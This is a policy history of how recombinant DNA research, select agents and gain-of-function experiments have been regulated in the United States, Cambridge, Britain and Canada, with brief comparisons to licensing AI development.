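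Most of the letters about the members' draft of July 1975 called it too lax, and the members appointed a new subcommittee to revise it. NIH then took the proposal to a second committee, whose consultants included specialists in law, ethics and consumer affairs. But NIH funded the research it was regulating, and it acknowledged in *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, that confidence in the Guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

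### Cambridge asks its own citizens

The first serious outside check came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory that some of its own biologists opposed. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, held a public hearing on June 23, 1976, the day NIH released the Guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

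The city council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan wrote that he had not filled the board with scientists because they disagreed about the hazard and he would have struggled to find any without a settled view (City of Cambridge, 1976). He also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutrals, because the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He chose residents instead, including a nun who worked for a local hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, and a physician who specialized in infectious diseases.

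The board heard about 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the debate, both praised the board's work in the Crimson's *DNA Eventually*.

In February 1977 the council voted nine to none to make most of the board's advice law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. A new city committee would review all proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The ordinance banned any experiment that needed more than P3 with EK2, and it required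 EK2 for all P3 work. The biologist with the purified chicken gene therefore could not have chosen P3 with EK1 in Cambridge, and her colleague could not have run his shotgun experiment on adult human DNA there.

This was much closer to licensing than anything NIH could impose. The National Library of Medicine's overview incorrectly states that no federal, state or local controls became law in the 1970s.

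### Congress and the scientists' lobby

Cambridge's example made research universities worry that they would have to work under a different law in every city. The first federal bill came from Fredrickson's staff and aimed mainly to override local rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In the spring of 1977 many researchers urged Congress to set uniform national standards, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

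Biologists disliked the bill that Senator Edward Kennedy proposed. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill, it would have created a federal commission to license research facilities, inspect them and revoke violators' licenses, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. Six of the commission's eleven members would have been non-biologists. The bill would also have let cities set stricter rules.

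Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes how scientists who had first raised the alarm now campaigned against the bill's toughest provisions. They said new findings had convinced them the work was safe. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who had voted against the Asilomar statement, warned senators of a threat to scientific freedom. Harvard lobbied hard for a clause that would override local law. A congressional aide told The Harvard Crimson, in *Playing to Win*, that the House version was "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

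During this campaign, a breach of the Guidelines at UCSF became known. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher there, cloned the rat gene for insulin using a vector that the RAC had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He apparently did not know at first that approval and certification were different. According to Cook-Deegan's account, he learned of the problem at a laboratory meeting on February 4. He still went on to confirm on March 2 that the cloning had worked. He destroyed the bacteria on March 19, after his department chair had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, and repeated the experiment with a certified vector. UCSF announced the cloning in May without mentioning the first experiment.

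The public learned of UCSF's use of an uncertified vector in September, from a reporter at *Science*. Senate hearings followed, but neither UCSF nor NIH took further action. The vector was safer than the alternatives, and NIH had certified it in July. The case exposed weak enforcement. NIH's recombinant DNA office admitted it was "desperately understaffed", and a senior official had discussed the matter months before it became public.

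The licensing bill failed despite the breach. Johnson records that one bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A milder bill in 1980 would only have required researchers not covered by the Guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it either.

### Britain's advisory group

Britain involved a wider range of people in oversight and covered private work sooner. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, set up in late 1976, examined laboratories' proposals and advised them on precautions. The education secretary named its first 13 members in Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament. They included research scientists, managers from the companies Beechams and ICI, and people from outside the field, such as the director of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity. Employee representatives nominated by the Trades Union Congress,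 the national federation of unions, joined later.

Laboratories notified the group voluntarily at first. Twenty-seven centers reported 100 experiments to it in 1977, according to *New rules for genetic biologists* (The Press, 1978). From August 1978, everyone who planned such work had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. This duty applied to companies as well as universities, whereas the American Guidelines never bound companies. The new requirement was still a notice system rather than a licensing system in Biber and Ruhl's sense.

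The union members' influence had limits. In December 1977 the group voted to restrict access to proposals that a company considered commercially sensitive to members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration. The union nominees abstained and had not signed by the following month, according to Hansard (1978). They kept their seats but could not examine some of the industrial work, although employees had an obvious interest in its safety.

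### The rules loosen

By 1978 NIH had concluded that its rules were stricter than necessary. It reissued them that December with a procedure for future changes, which included publishing proposals in advance and debating them in open session. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, had pressed for broader membership on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), and NIH added 14 members, six of them non-biologists.

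The larger committee kept loosening the rules. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. Many scientists using K-12 now had to notify only their local committee. In July 1981 NIH exempted most K-12 work from the rules.

In April 1981 Baltimore and another Asilomar participant, Allan Campbell, proposed going further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. After months of argument the RAC voted 17–3 for a rival plan that relaxed the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

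### Self-government or control by scientists?

Admirers see this as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits the researchers' willingness to pause exciting work and their openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, argues similarly in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that the caution delayed the research by two or three years at most, and thinks it made the public more willing to trust scientists' warnings. He concedes that the Asilomar invitation list was narrow, and that in theory a funding agency should not also oversee the research.

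Critics argue that scientists acted early to keep control of the decision, and there is also good evidence for this view. Fredrickson himself calls the belief in scientific autonomy the "central dramatic theme" of the controversy, and many of the biologists who asked for caution in 1974 opposed a licensing commission three years later.

Both readings can be true, since people can worry sincerely about a hazard and also want to manage it themselves. Capture is a more specific charge, that the rules moved away from their public purpose, which NIH stated as protecting laboratory workers, the public and the environment. The rules did move toward what researchers wanted, but this went against that purpose only if the hazard justified the original strictness, and by 1982 many people thought the early estimates of the hazard had been exaggerated. The RAC's refusal to make the rules voluntary also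 counts against the charge.

The criticism that the scientists neglected deliberate misuse holds up better. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told The Harvard Crimson that people had "completely ignored" it and worried almost entirely about accidents. The RAC did consider a ban on using the technique for biological weapons in June 1982, but decided that the existing international treaty was enough.

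By Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, historians were also examining the financial interests involved. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the effort before the conference. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Scientists and universities with a financial stake in the technique were helping to decide how freely people could use it, though this does not show that the safety concerns were insincere.

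On the anniversary of the Cambridge hearings, Cambridge Day (2026) reported that eight other cities and two states had passed their own laws, and that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, believes clear local rules helped attract Biogen, which opened its first US site there in 1983. He has an interest in thinking so, and the nearby universities were surely a large part of the appeal. Still, the scientists who lobbied Congress in 1977 had feared that outside control would stifle their field, but the field grew into a major industry in a city that requires companies to have permits.

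## What does a license to hold dangerous pathogens require?

NIH's Guidelines applied only to people who took NIH money, and the Cambridge ordinance applied only within the city. In the early 1990s, most Americans could legally keep plague bacteria in a freezer without telling anyone, as long as they did not intend to use them as a weapon. Congress closed that gap in two steps, in 1996 and 2002. The biologists at Asilomar had worried about accidents, but Congress was reacting each time to a person who had sought out or used a pathogen.

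### From a mail order to the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist and former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland repository that supplies microbes to laboratories. A telephone operator there alerted the authorities, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. Harris had lied to get the vials. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

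His crime was lying. A history by the Federal Select Agent Program (2023) confirms that no federal rule then required laboratories to register before exchanging human pathogens or to report the exchanges. In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The draft rule drew 67 written responses, most of them favorable, according to the Federal Register (1996).

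But the 1996 law controlled only transfers. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register. Members of Congress knew about this weakness before 2001, and the chairman of a U.S. House hearing complained of "inadequate controls on who can possess these deadly agents".

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed four letters containing anthrax spores. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. That October, the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people from possessing listed agents, and in June 2002 a second law required everyone else to register before possessing them. The second law applies to both companies and universities, regardless of who funds the work. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered organizations in 2024, of which 17% were commercial.

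### How the Select Agent Program works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, runs the program with the Department of Agriculture. The HHS list has 36 entries, from Ebola virus to ricin, a poison in castor beans. Eight more, including anthrax, are on a list the two departments share, and the Department of Agriculture also lists threats to animals and crops. The 2002 law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, requires HHS to consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. HHS must also consult scientists from professional groups and review the list at least every two years.

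An organization needs a certificate of registration, which is in substance a license. Under the current regulations, in the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, each certificate covers one location, named agents and specified activities, and lasts no more than three years. The organization needs prior approval even to change its activities. It must also appoint a "Responsible Official" who is physically present, has authority to act for the organization, and inspects every registered room each year.

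Each person with access needs separate approval. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and security databases for people barred from access. They include anyone convicted of or indicted for a serious crime, unlawful drug users, people a court has committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries the US considers sponsors of terrorism. In 2021, 8,367 people had active clearances, and the program denied access to 22 people.

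Since 2012 the program has set additional requirements for the agents it considers most dangerous, which it calls Tier 1. Separate rules apply to smallpox virus.

| | Any listed agent | Tier 1 agents, such as anthrax and Ebola | Smallpox virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | FBI check and government approval | The employer must also judge each person's suitability beforehand and keep monitoring it | Anyone unescorted also needs a Top Secret clearance |
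| Building | Locked storage, away from public areas | Three barriers and an intrusion alarm, with help arriving within 15 minutes or barriers that hold until it does | Four barriers, including a perimeter fence, with guards on site at all times |

Government inspectors may enter any registered site without notice and copy its records. They carried out 206 inspections in 2021, when 233 organizations had certificates. A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it has since found the missing material. It must also report any release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary containment. The public learns little from these reports because the 2002 law exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The program can publish totals.

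Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registering faces up to five years in prison, and a person in a forbidden category faces up to ten. Unauthorized possession of smallpox virus carries a minimum sentence of 25 years. Regulators can also fine an organization up to $500,000 per violation or revoke its certificate. A refused applicant can appeal to the HHS secretary, but the regulations give outsiders no way to appeal an approval.

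Severe penalties can discourage scientists from making required reports. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, told the authorities that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing from his laboratory. They arrested him and charged him with smuggling and lying to federal officials. That September prosecutors added 54 charges, including theft and fraud, according to The Scientist's *Plague researcher charged with new crimes*. He received a two-year prison sentence, mostly for offenses involving research contracts. Although Butler had broken the law, his case gave other scientists reason to hesitate before reporting a missing vial.

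A drafting error also left a gap in the criminal law for 14 years. Congress had defined the forbidden agents by citing two numbered sections of the HHS regulations. In 2005 HHS renumbered its regulations and moved its list to a section the statute did not cite. In 2017 a Georgia man went to a hospital and said he had tried to make ricin and got it on himself. Police found ricin in his car, and prosecutors charged him with possessing it without registration. A judge dismissed the case in 2018 because ricin was no longer on any list the statute cited (House Judiciary Committee, *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019*, 2019). Congress corrected the reference in 2019.

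### How scientists influenced the list

Scientists used the formal role that the 2002 law gave them. When CDC circulated a draft list that year, laboratory safety specialists and a professional society complained that it ignored established standards, Brickley reported in *CDC rule said to be unscientific*. CDC made changes before finalizing the list that fall, according to The Scientist's *Deadly Selections*.

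The next dispute was about the deadline. Laboratories had to be fully registered by November 12, 2003, but three weeks earlier the agencies had finished only about half of the inspections. The American Society for Microbiology, the main professional body in the field, asked for a postponement and warned that biodefense research might stop (Perkel, *'Select agent' clearances delayed*). On November 3 the government began allowing provisional certificates, and provisional access for people whose security checks were still pending (Federal Register, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, 2005). Scientists could keep working but still had to pass the checks. This looks more like a regulator coping with its own backlog than like regulatory capture.

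By 2009, about 12,000 people had clearance to work with 82 listed agents. The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* described agreement on a reform as doubtful because scientists' complaints varied so much. The review led to a tiered system. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) set out the new rule, which reserved the strictest security for the most dangerous agents and dropped several others from the list.

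Further removals have been slower. In 2016 HHS considered delisting several more agents, including three species of *Brucella* and *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. It left the list unchanged after two rounds of public comment and advice from experts inside and outside government. The *Brucella* species have since come off, but *Coxiella* remains. *Brucella* and *Coxiella* caused the only three illnesses from workplace exposure that the program had recorded by 2023. The case for removing them was still reasonable, because neither spreads easily between people and the list is meant for severe threats to the public. But once an organism leaves the list, labs no longer have to report accidents with it to the program.

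None of this fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture very well, because researchers won changes in public, through a procedure Congress wrote, and officials rejected some proposals. The scientists had more influence over which organisms were on the list than over how the government screened the people who handled them.

### The insider problem

Screening is the part of the program most relevant to the anthrax letters, but it might not have stopped them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court heard the evidence.

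Part of that evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters included a few unusual variants, and the FBI looked for the same mutations in more than 900 samples of the strain from various laboratories. Eight samples had all four mutations it tested for, and investigators traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's care. A National Academies committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case or say whether Ivins was guilty.

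The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories kept for research, so the attacker was probably not an outsider who grew anthrax from a natural source. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, the attacker could pass the background check that Congress introduced in response. Ivins kept his access to dangerous pathogens for years after the 2002 law took effect. A database search finds convictions and court orders, but it reveals little about whether a trusted employee's mental state is getting worse.

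The Tier 1 rules of 2012 deal with this more directly. Employers must train staff to report worrying behavior in themselves and their colleagues, and must keep assessing everyone with access. Reporting depends on staff being willing to speak up, and it is hard to know how often they do. An AI license would face a similar difficulty, because the people best placed to steal a model's weights include employees the developer has already vetted.

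### Canada licenses by risk group

Canada's 2009 Human Pathogens and Toxins Act sorts human pathogens into three groups by the risk they pose. Those in Risk Group 2 pose a moderate risk to an individual and a low risk to the public. Those in Risk Group 3 pose a high risk to an individual but a low risk to the public, and those in Risk Group 4 pose a high risk to both. Since December 2015, anyone who possesses, uses, produces, stores or imports an organism from any of these groups has needed a license from the Public Health Agency of Canada, unless an exemption applies. The act's schedules name many organisms, but the act also covers unnamed ones that fit the description of a risk group.

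The difference is large for private laboratories. A company that grows tuberculosis bacteria needs a license in Canada but would need no select agent registration in the United States, because tuberculosis is not on the American list. NIH's Guidelines sort organisms into four similar groups, but the Guidelines are only a condition of funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens happens in the private sector. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy on all biohazards (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). That would bring the range of organisms covered closer to Canada's, but not the range of laboratories.

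Canada's approach requires the regulator to license a great deal of work that could never start an epidemic, because Risk Group 2 includes *Salmonella* and other microbes that ordinary hospital and food laboratories handle every day. Canada limits the burden by requiring personal security clearances only for people who handle a short list of agents that could serve as weapons, so it still relies partly on a list.

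### What a list misses

Officials can list an organism only after they know about it. The virus that causes SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, but HHS did not add it to the list until 2012, even though it must review the list every two years. SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, is still not listed. In 2021 HHS added only hybrids, meaning SARS-CoV-2 that somebody has deliberately modified to carry genes for the older virus's virulence factors, which help it cause disease. Canada puts unmodified SARS-CoV-2 in Risk Group 3, so a laboratory there needs a license to grow it.

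A list can also miss organisms altered in the laboratory, though the American rules do cover genetically modified versions of listed agents and DNA that can produce a listed virus. HHS can exempt a weakened strain of a listed organism, but the exemption ends if a scientist restores or enhances its virulence. For smallpox, Congress wrote a genetic definition that includes any derivative of the main smallpox virus that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence.

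All of these provisions apply only to work that starts with a listed organism. If a scientist makes an unlisted virus spread more easily, the result is usually outside the program, however dangerous it has become, until HHS amends the list. AI developers are in roughly this position at the start of every training run, because the model can't do anything harmful yet. A license that depended on a list of known dangerous models would therefore come too late.

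The program has one part that looks at the experiment as well as the organism. Even a registered laboratory must get HHS's written approval before doing any of three things:

- giving a listed agent resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control
- making DNA that contains the genes for the most potent listed toxins, those that kill half of the test animals at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight
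- combining SARS-CoV-2 with the virulence factors of the older SARS virus, or the reverse

These approvals are permits that a laboratory needs in addition to its license. Making a virus more transmissible is a restricted experiment only if the work fits one of the descriptions on the list. The US government has handled most such work through conditions on its grants.

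## How has the United States controlled gain-of-function research?

Since 2012 the US government has controlled gain-of-function research mainly by setting conditions on its grants, and at times by refusing to fund the work. Officials have rewritten the rules repeatedly. Most disputes have been about which experiments the rules should cover and whether the agency that funds an experiment should also judge its danger.

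### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu sometimes infects people who handle sick poultry, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two research groups with NIH funding announced that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

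*Fauci hearing fact-check* (Gounder, 2026) reports that Fouchier's group made three deliberate changes to the virus's genes, then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times so that it could adapt. The group concluded that as few as five changes to its proteins might be enough for airborne spread. The virus killed ferrets when the researchers put a large dose into the windpipe, but none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died.

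The experiment gave surveillance laboratories a list of mutations to look for in the next poultry outbreak. Kawaoka also argued that the work showed why countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted that such findings would hold outside the laboratory. He cited a mutation that crippled a common flu strain when virologists inserted it but later helped the same strain as it evolved in the wild. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) includes his example and describes how the government decided whether to let the groups publish.

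Some scientists feared that the two papers would serve as instructions for a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts, first recommended publishing them with some details removed. In early 2012 officials called the board back to consider revised drafts. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the research, argued for full publication. Both had publicly defended the experiments in a newspaper article the previous December. The board voted to publish both papers.

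In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary moratorium limited to experiments that made highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals. According to Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Fauci supported continuing it while the government worked out a policy, and the researchers ended it a year later, shortly before new federal rules came out.

### Seven policies in fourteen years

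The government first responded with a 2012 policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. Six more policies followed, though one never took effect.

| Policy | What it covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | Government-funded experiments with specified dangerous agents that someone could misuse | The funding agency |
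| H5N1 framework, 2013 | Gain-of-function research on H5N1 that HHS was considering funding | HHS |
| Institutional dual-use policy, 2014 | Experiments with 15 listed agents and toxins, whoever paid, at institutions with federal life sciences funding | A review committee at the institution, working with the funding agency |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | The White House set the terms, NIH picked out its affected projects, and agency heads could grant exceptions |
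| Review framework, 2017 | HHS-funded work with pathogens that scientists had enhanced and that could cause a pandemic | The funding agency chose which proposals to refer, and an HHS panel reviewed them |
| Combined policy, 2024, never in effect | Dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and the funding agency, with department review for the riskiest work |
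| Policy of July 2026 | Seven kinds of dangerous outcome, with any biological agent | A funding ban, with one government-wide body reviewing uncertain cases |

All seven depend on federal money. The 2014 institutional policy went a little further than most, because a university with federal life sciences funding also had to review privately funded projects that used the listed agents.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

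The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at government laboratories, none of which involved a gain-of-function experiment. In June, dozens of CDC employees may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1 someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. Then news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus.

That July, Lipsitch and about 20 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted to call for a moratorium, but others thought that went too far. The group settled on a statement asking for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits, and hundreds of scientists signed it. A rival group called Scientists for Science expressed confidence in existing safety standards and also collected hundreds of signatures. One of its organizers, the Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello, argued that nobody can tell scientists what to work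 on because nobody knows where the next good result will come from.

The White House paused new funding in October. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects it believed the pause covered. The pause exempted naturally occurring viruses, but researchers said it still interrupted low-risk work. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, had to stop all his laboratory research on seasonal flu. He had not proposed making a new virus, and suspected that reviewers had misunderstood his grant.

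Outsiders still cannot be sure how much research stopped. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives a total of 21 projects. Gounder reports that congressional researchers later could not determine which of 36 initial projects ended up on hold.

### How the definition narrowed

While funding was on hold, the biosecurity board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need extra oversight. White House guidance of January 2017 turned this into a two-part test. The new review applied only if the germ was a potential pandemic pathogen, meaning it was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, and a scientist had enhanced it to that point. Unmodified natural viruses did not qualify, however dangerous they were, and the guidance exempted surveillance and vaccine production.

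Requiring a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent excluded a lot of research from review. Zimmer and Mueller (2022), writing in The New York Times, noted that the virus behind COVID-19 has a low fatality rate but caused worldwide devastation because it is so contagious. A laboratory virus with the same traits might have escaped review.

HHS was the only department to build a review process under the guidance. It published its framework in December 2017, and NIH resumed funding the same day. But the HHS panel saw only proposals a funding agency sent it. At Fauci's institute, an internal committee decided which ones to refer, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. A researcher whose proposal needed department review could accept the review, remove or change the risky part, or submit something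 else.

When researchers drop a dangerous experiment to avoid a review, that may be what the public would want, but they may also be giving up valuable work because the review is slow. NIH referred only four projects to HHS, and HHS never published how many proposals applicants withdrew after a referral, so outsiders can't tell how often either happened.

One anonymous scientist described the process to Undark. In February 2022 the scientist's team applied to study mutations that helped the COVID-19 virus thrive in people, using a weakened version of the original strain. Expert reviewers thought the project worth funding, but NIH insisted on department review over the team's objections. The panel gave the team no template for its application, which it submitted only in January 2024, after more than a year of exchanges with officials. In July the panel turned the project down, partly because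 so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

This is one applicant's account, and HHS did not discuss the case. Still, it shows that a small, secretive review process can frustrate researchers, who could not find out what would satisfy the panel, as well as critics, since the public was unable to learn what the panel was approving.

### Why critics objected to funders as judges

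NIH exists to support research, but these policies also required it to identify research too dangerous to support. Stanford scholars who wanted a new regulator argue in Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research* that the two aims sometimes conflict. An official who refers a grant to a panel for further review delays a project the agency has already judged worthwhile. If the panel finds the work dangerous, the agency has to explain why it wanted to fund it.

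Goodrum, a virologist, told PolitiFact that much gain-of-function research carries very little risk, that institutions and funders review experiments carefully, and that no science in the United States proceeds without this sort of oversight. The last claim is too strong, since most of the federal rules on gain-of-function research do not bind a company that takes no federal money.

Virologists and funders influenced the rules, but the evidence doesn't show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. As Gounder points out, the narrow 2017 definition came from a White House process and the biosecurity board's advice, not from Fauci's institute. In January 2023 the same board called the definition too narrow. It recommended covering pathogens that are only moderately transmissible or moderately virulent, and dropping the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. A board that served only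 virologists' interests would have had little reason to ask for this. NIH's conflict of interest as gatekeeper is a stronger objection, because it existed whether or not any official acted in bad faith.

### The Wuhan grant

The most bitter argument about this gatekeeping is over a grant from Fauci's institute to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study coronaviruses in bats. EcoHealth received about $3.75 million over five years and passed $598,611 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

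Researchers there gave a bat coronavirus called WIV1 spike proteins from other bat coronaviruses. A coronavirus uses these proteins to attach to cells. The altered viruses could infect human cells. In a later experiment, mice infected with one of them became sicker than mice infected with the original WIV1.

Making a virus that sickens mice more is a gain of function in the everyday sense, but NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied. It reasoned that nobody had shown these bat viruses to infect people, so nobody could reasonably expect the experiments to make them more transmissible or virulent in humans. Reason (2025) sides with the critics, arguing that the HHS panel should have reviewed the experiments but never got the chance. Other defenders of the grant note that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the changes had not given it that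 ability.

In May 2021 Fauci told the Senate that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying. Fauci was using the narrow regulatory definition of the term, while Paul was using the broad scientific one. Gounder thinks Fauci's categorical wording is open to challenge but finds no proof that he knowingly lied.

The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. In 2024, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely source, while the Democratic minority considered both a natural origin and an accident plausible.

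The grant also showed that funding conditions can be hard to enforce. NIH had required EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew ten times better than expected, but it waited about two years for the notice. Federal rules made EcoHealth responsible for monitoring the Wuhan laboratory, and when the laboratory stopped handing over documents, NIH had no way to make it comply. HHS eventually barred EcoHealth, the American intermediary, from federal funding for five years, but this did not produce the documents.

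### The policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House tried to fix the definition with a new policy that created two categories of research. Category 1 covered dual-use research, which for the first time could involve any organism or toxin on the select agent list. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and required review by the institution, the funding agency and its parent department. An experiment could now fall into Category 2 because it helped a virus evade existing immunity, even if it did not make the virus spread faster or cause worse disease.

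Scientists had opposed an earlier proposal, and Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the final rules as narrower than many of them had feared. COGR, an association of research universities, still complained of substantial new burdens. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus when he spoke to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would get few details about the risky projects.

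Critics of NIH objected that under the new policy, as Reason notes, funding agencies would still decide which experiments qualified for the toughest review.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, and universities that had spent a year preparing had to stop and wait for another set of rules.

### Executive Order 14292

The order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended federal funding for such research in the United States until a new policy was in place. The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy. It also had to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had mostly not covered.

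The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the order's list of worrying outcomes resembled the one in the old dual-use policies. An experiment likely to have one of these outcomes needed a review and a plan to reduce the risk under the old policies, but could lose its funding under the order.

NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. In June it told grantees, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), to identify current projects for suspension or termination. The new policy was due in early September 2025, but the government did not issue it until July 20, 2026.

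### What the 2026 policy bans

U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) abandons lists of organisms. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, and even to those that spoil food or damage equipment. Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" research if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

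1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, made from mirror images of life's normal molecules
2. interfering with helpful immunity or making a vaccine against the agent less effective
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
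6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This second condition is the main reason ordinary microbiology can still be legally funded, because laboratories routinely change microbes in ways that fit the list. Research that creates a mild drug-resistant strain, for example, would fit the third outcome but probably not meet the second condition.

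The government will not fund research that meets both conditions. But according to a footnote, officials should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. This is hard to reconcile with a flat ban, and it gives officials wide discretion over which projects the ban covers.

### How a project gets reviewed

The policy's second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences. Work qualifies only if experts think the outcome has a non-trivial likelihood, so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

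Suppose a virologist wants to grow a flu virus alongside antibodies from vaccinated people, to see which mutations let the virus escape the antibodies. Before applying for a grant, she must state in writing whether the project fits either category. If she thinks it may, she and a review committee at her institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.

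If a federal agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must include changes to the experiment that will prevent any dangerous gain of function. This requirement could conflict with her aim of finding escape mutations.

The plan then goes to a new independent, government-wide review body. Its members are officials and experts in fields including microbiology, law enforcement, ethics and cybersecurity. The government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days where practicable, or within 30 for emergencies and national security work. It must also report publicly on its recommendations every year.

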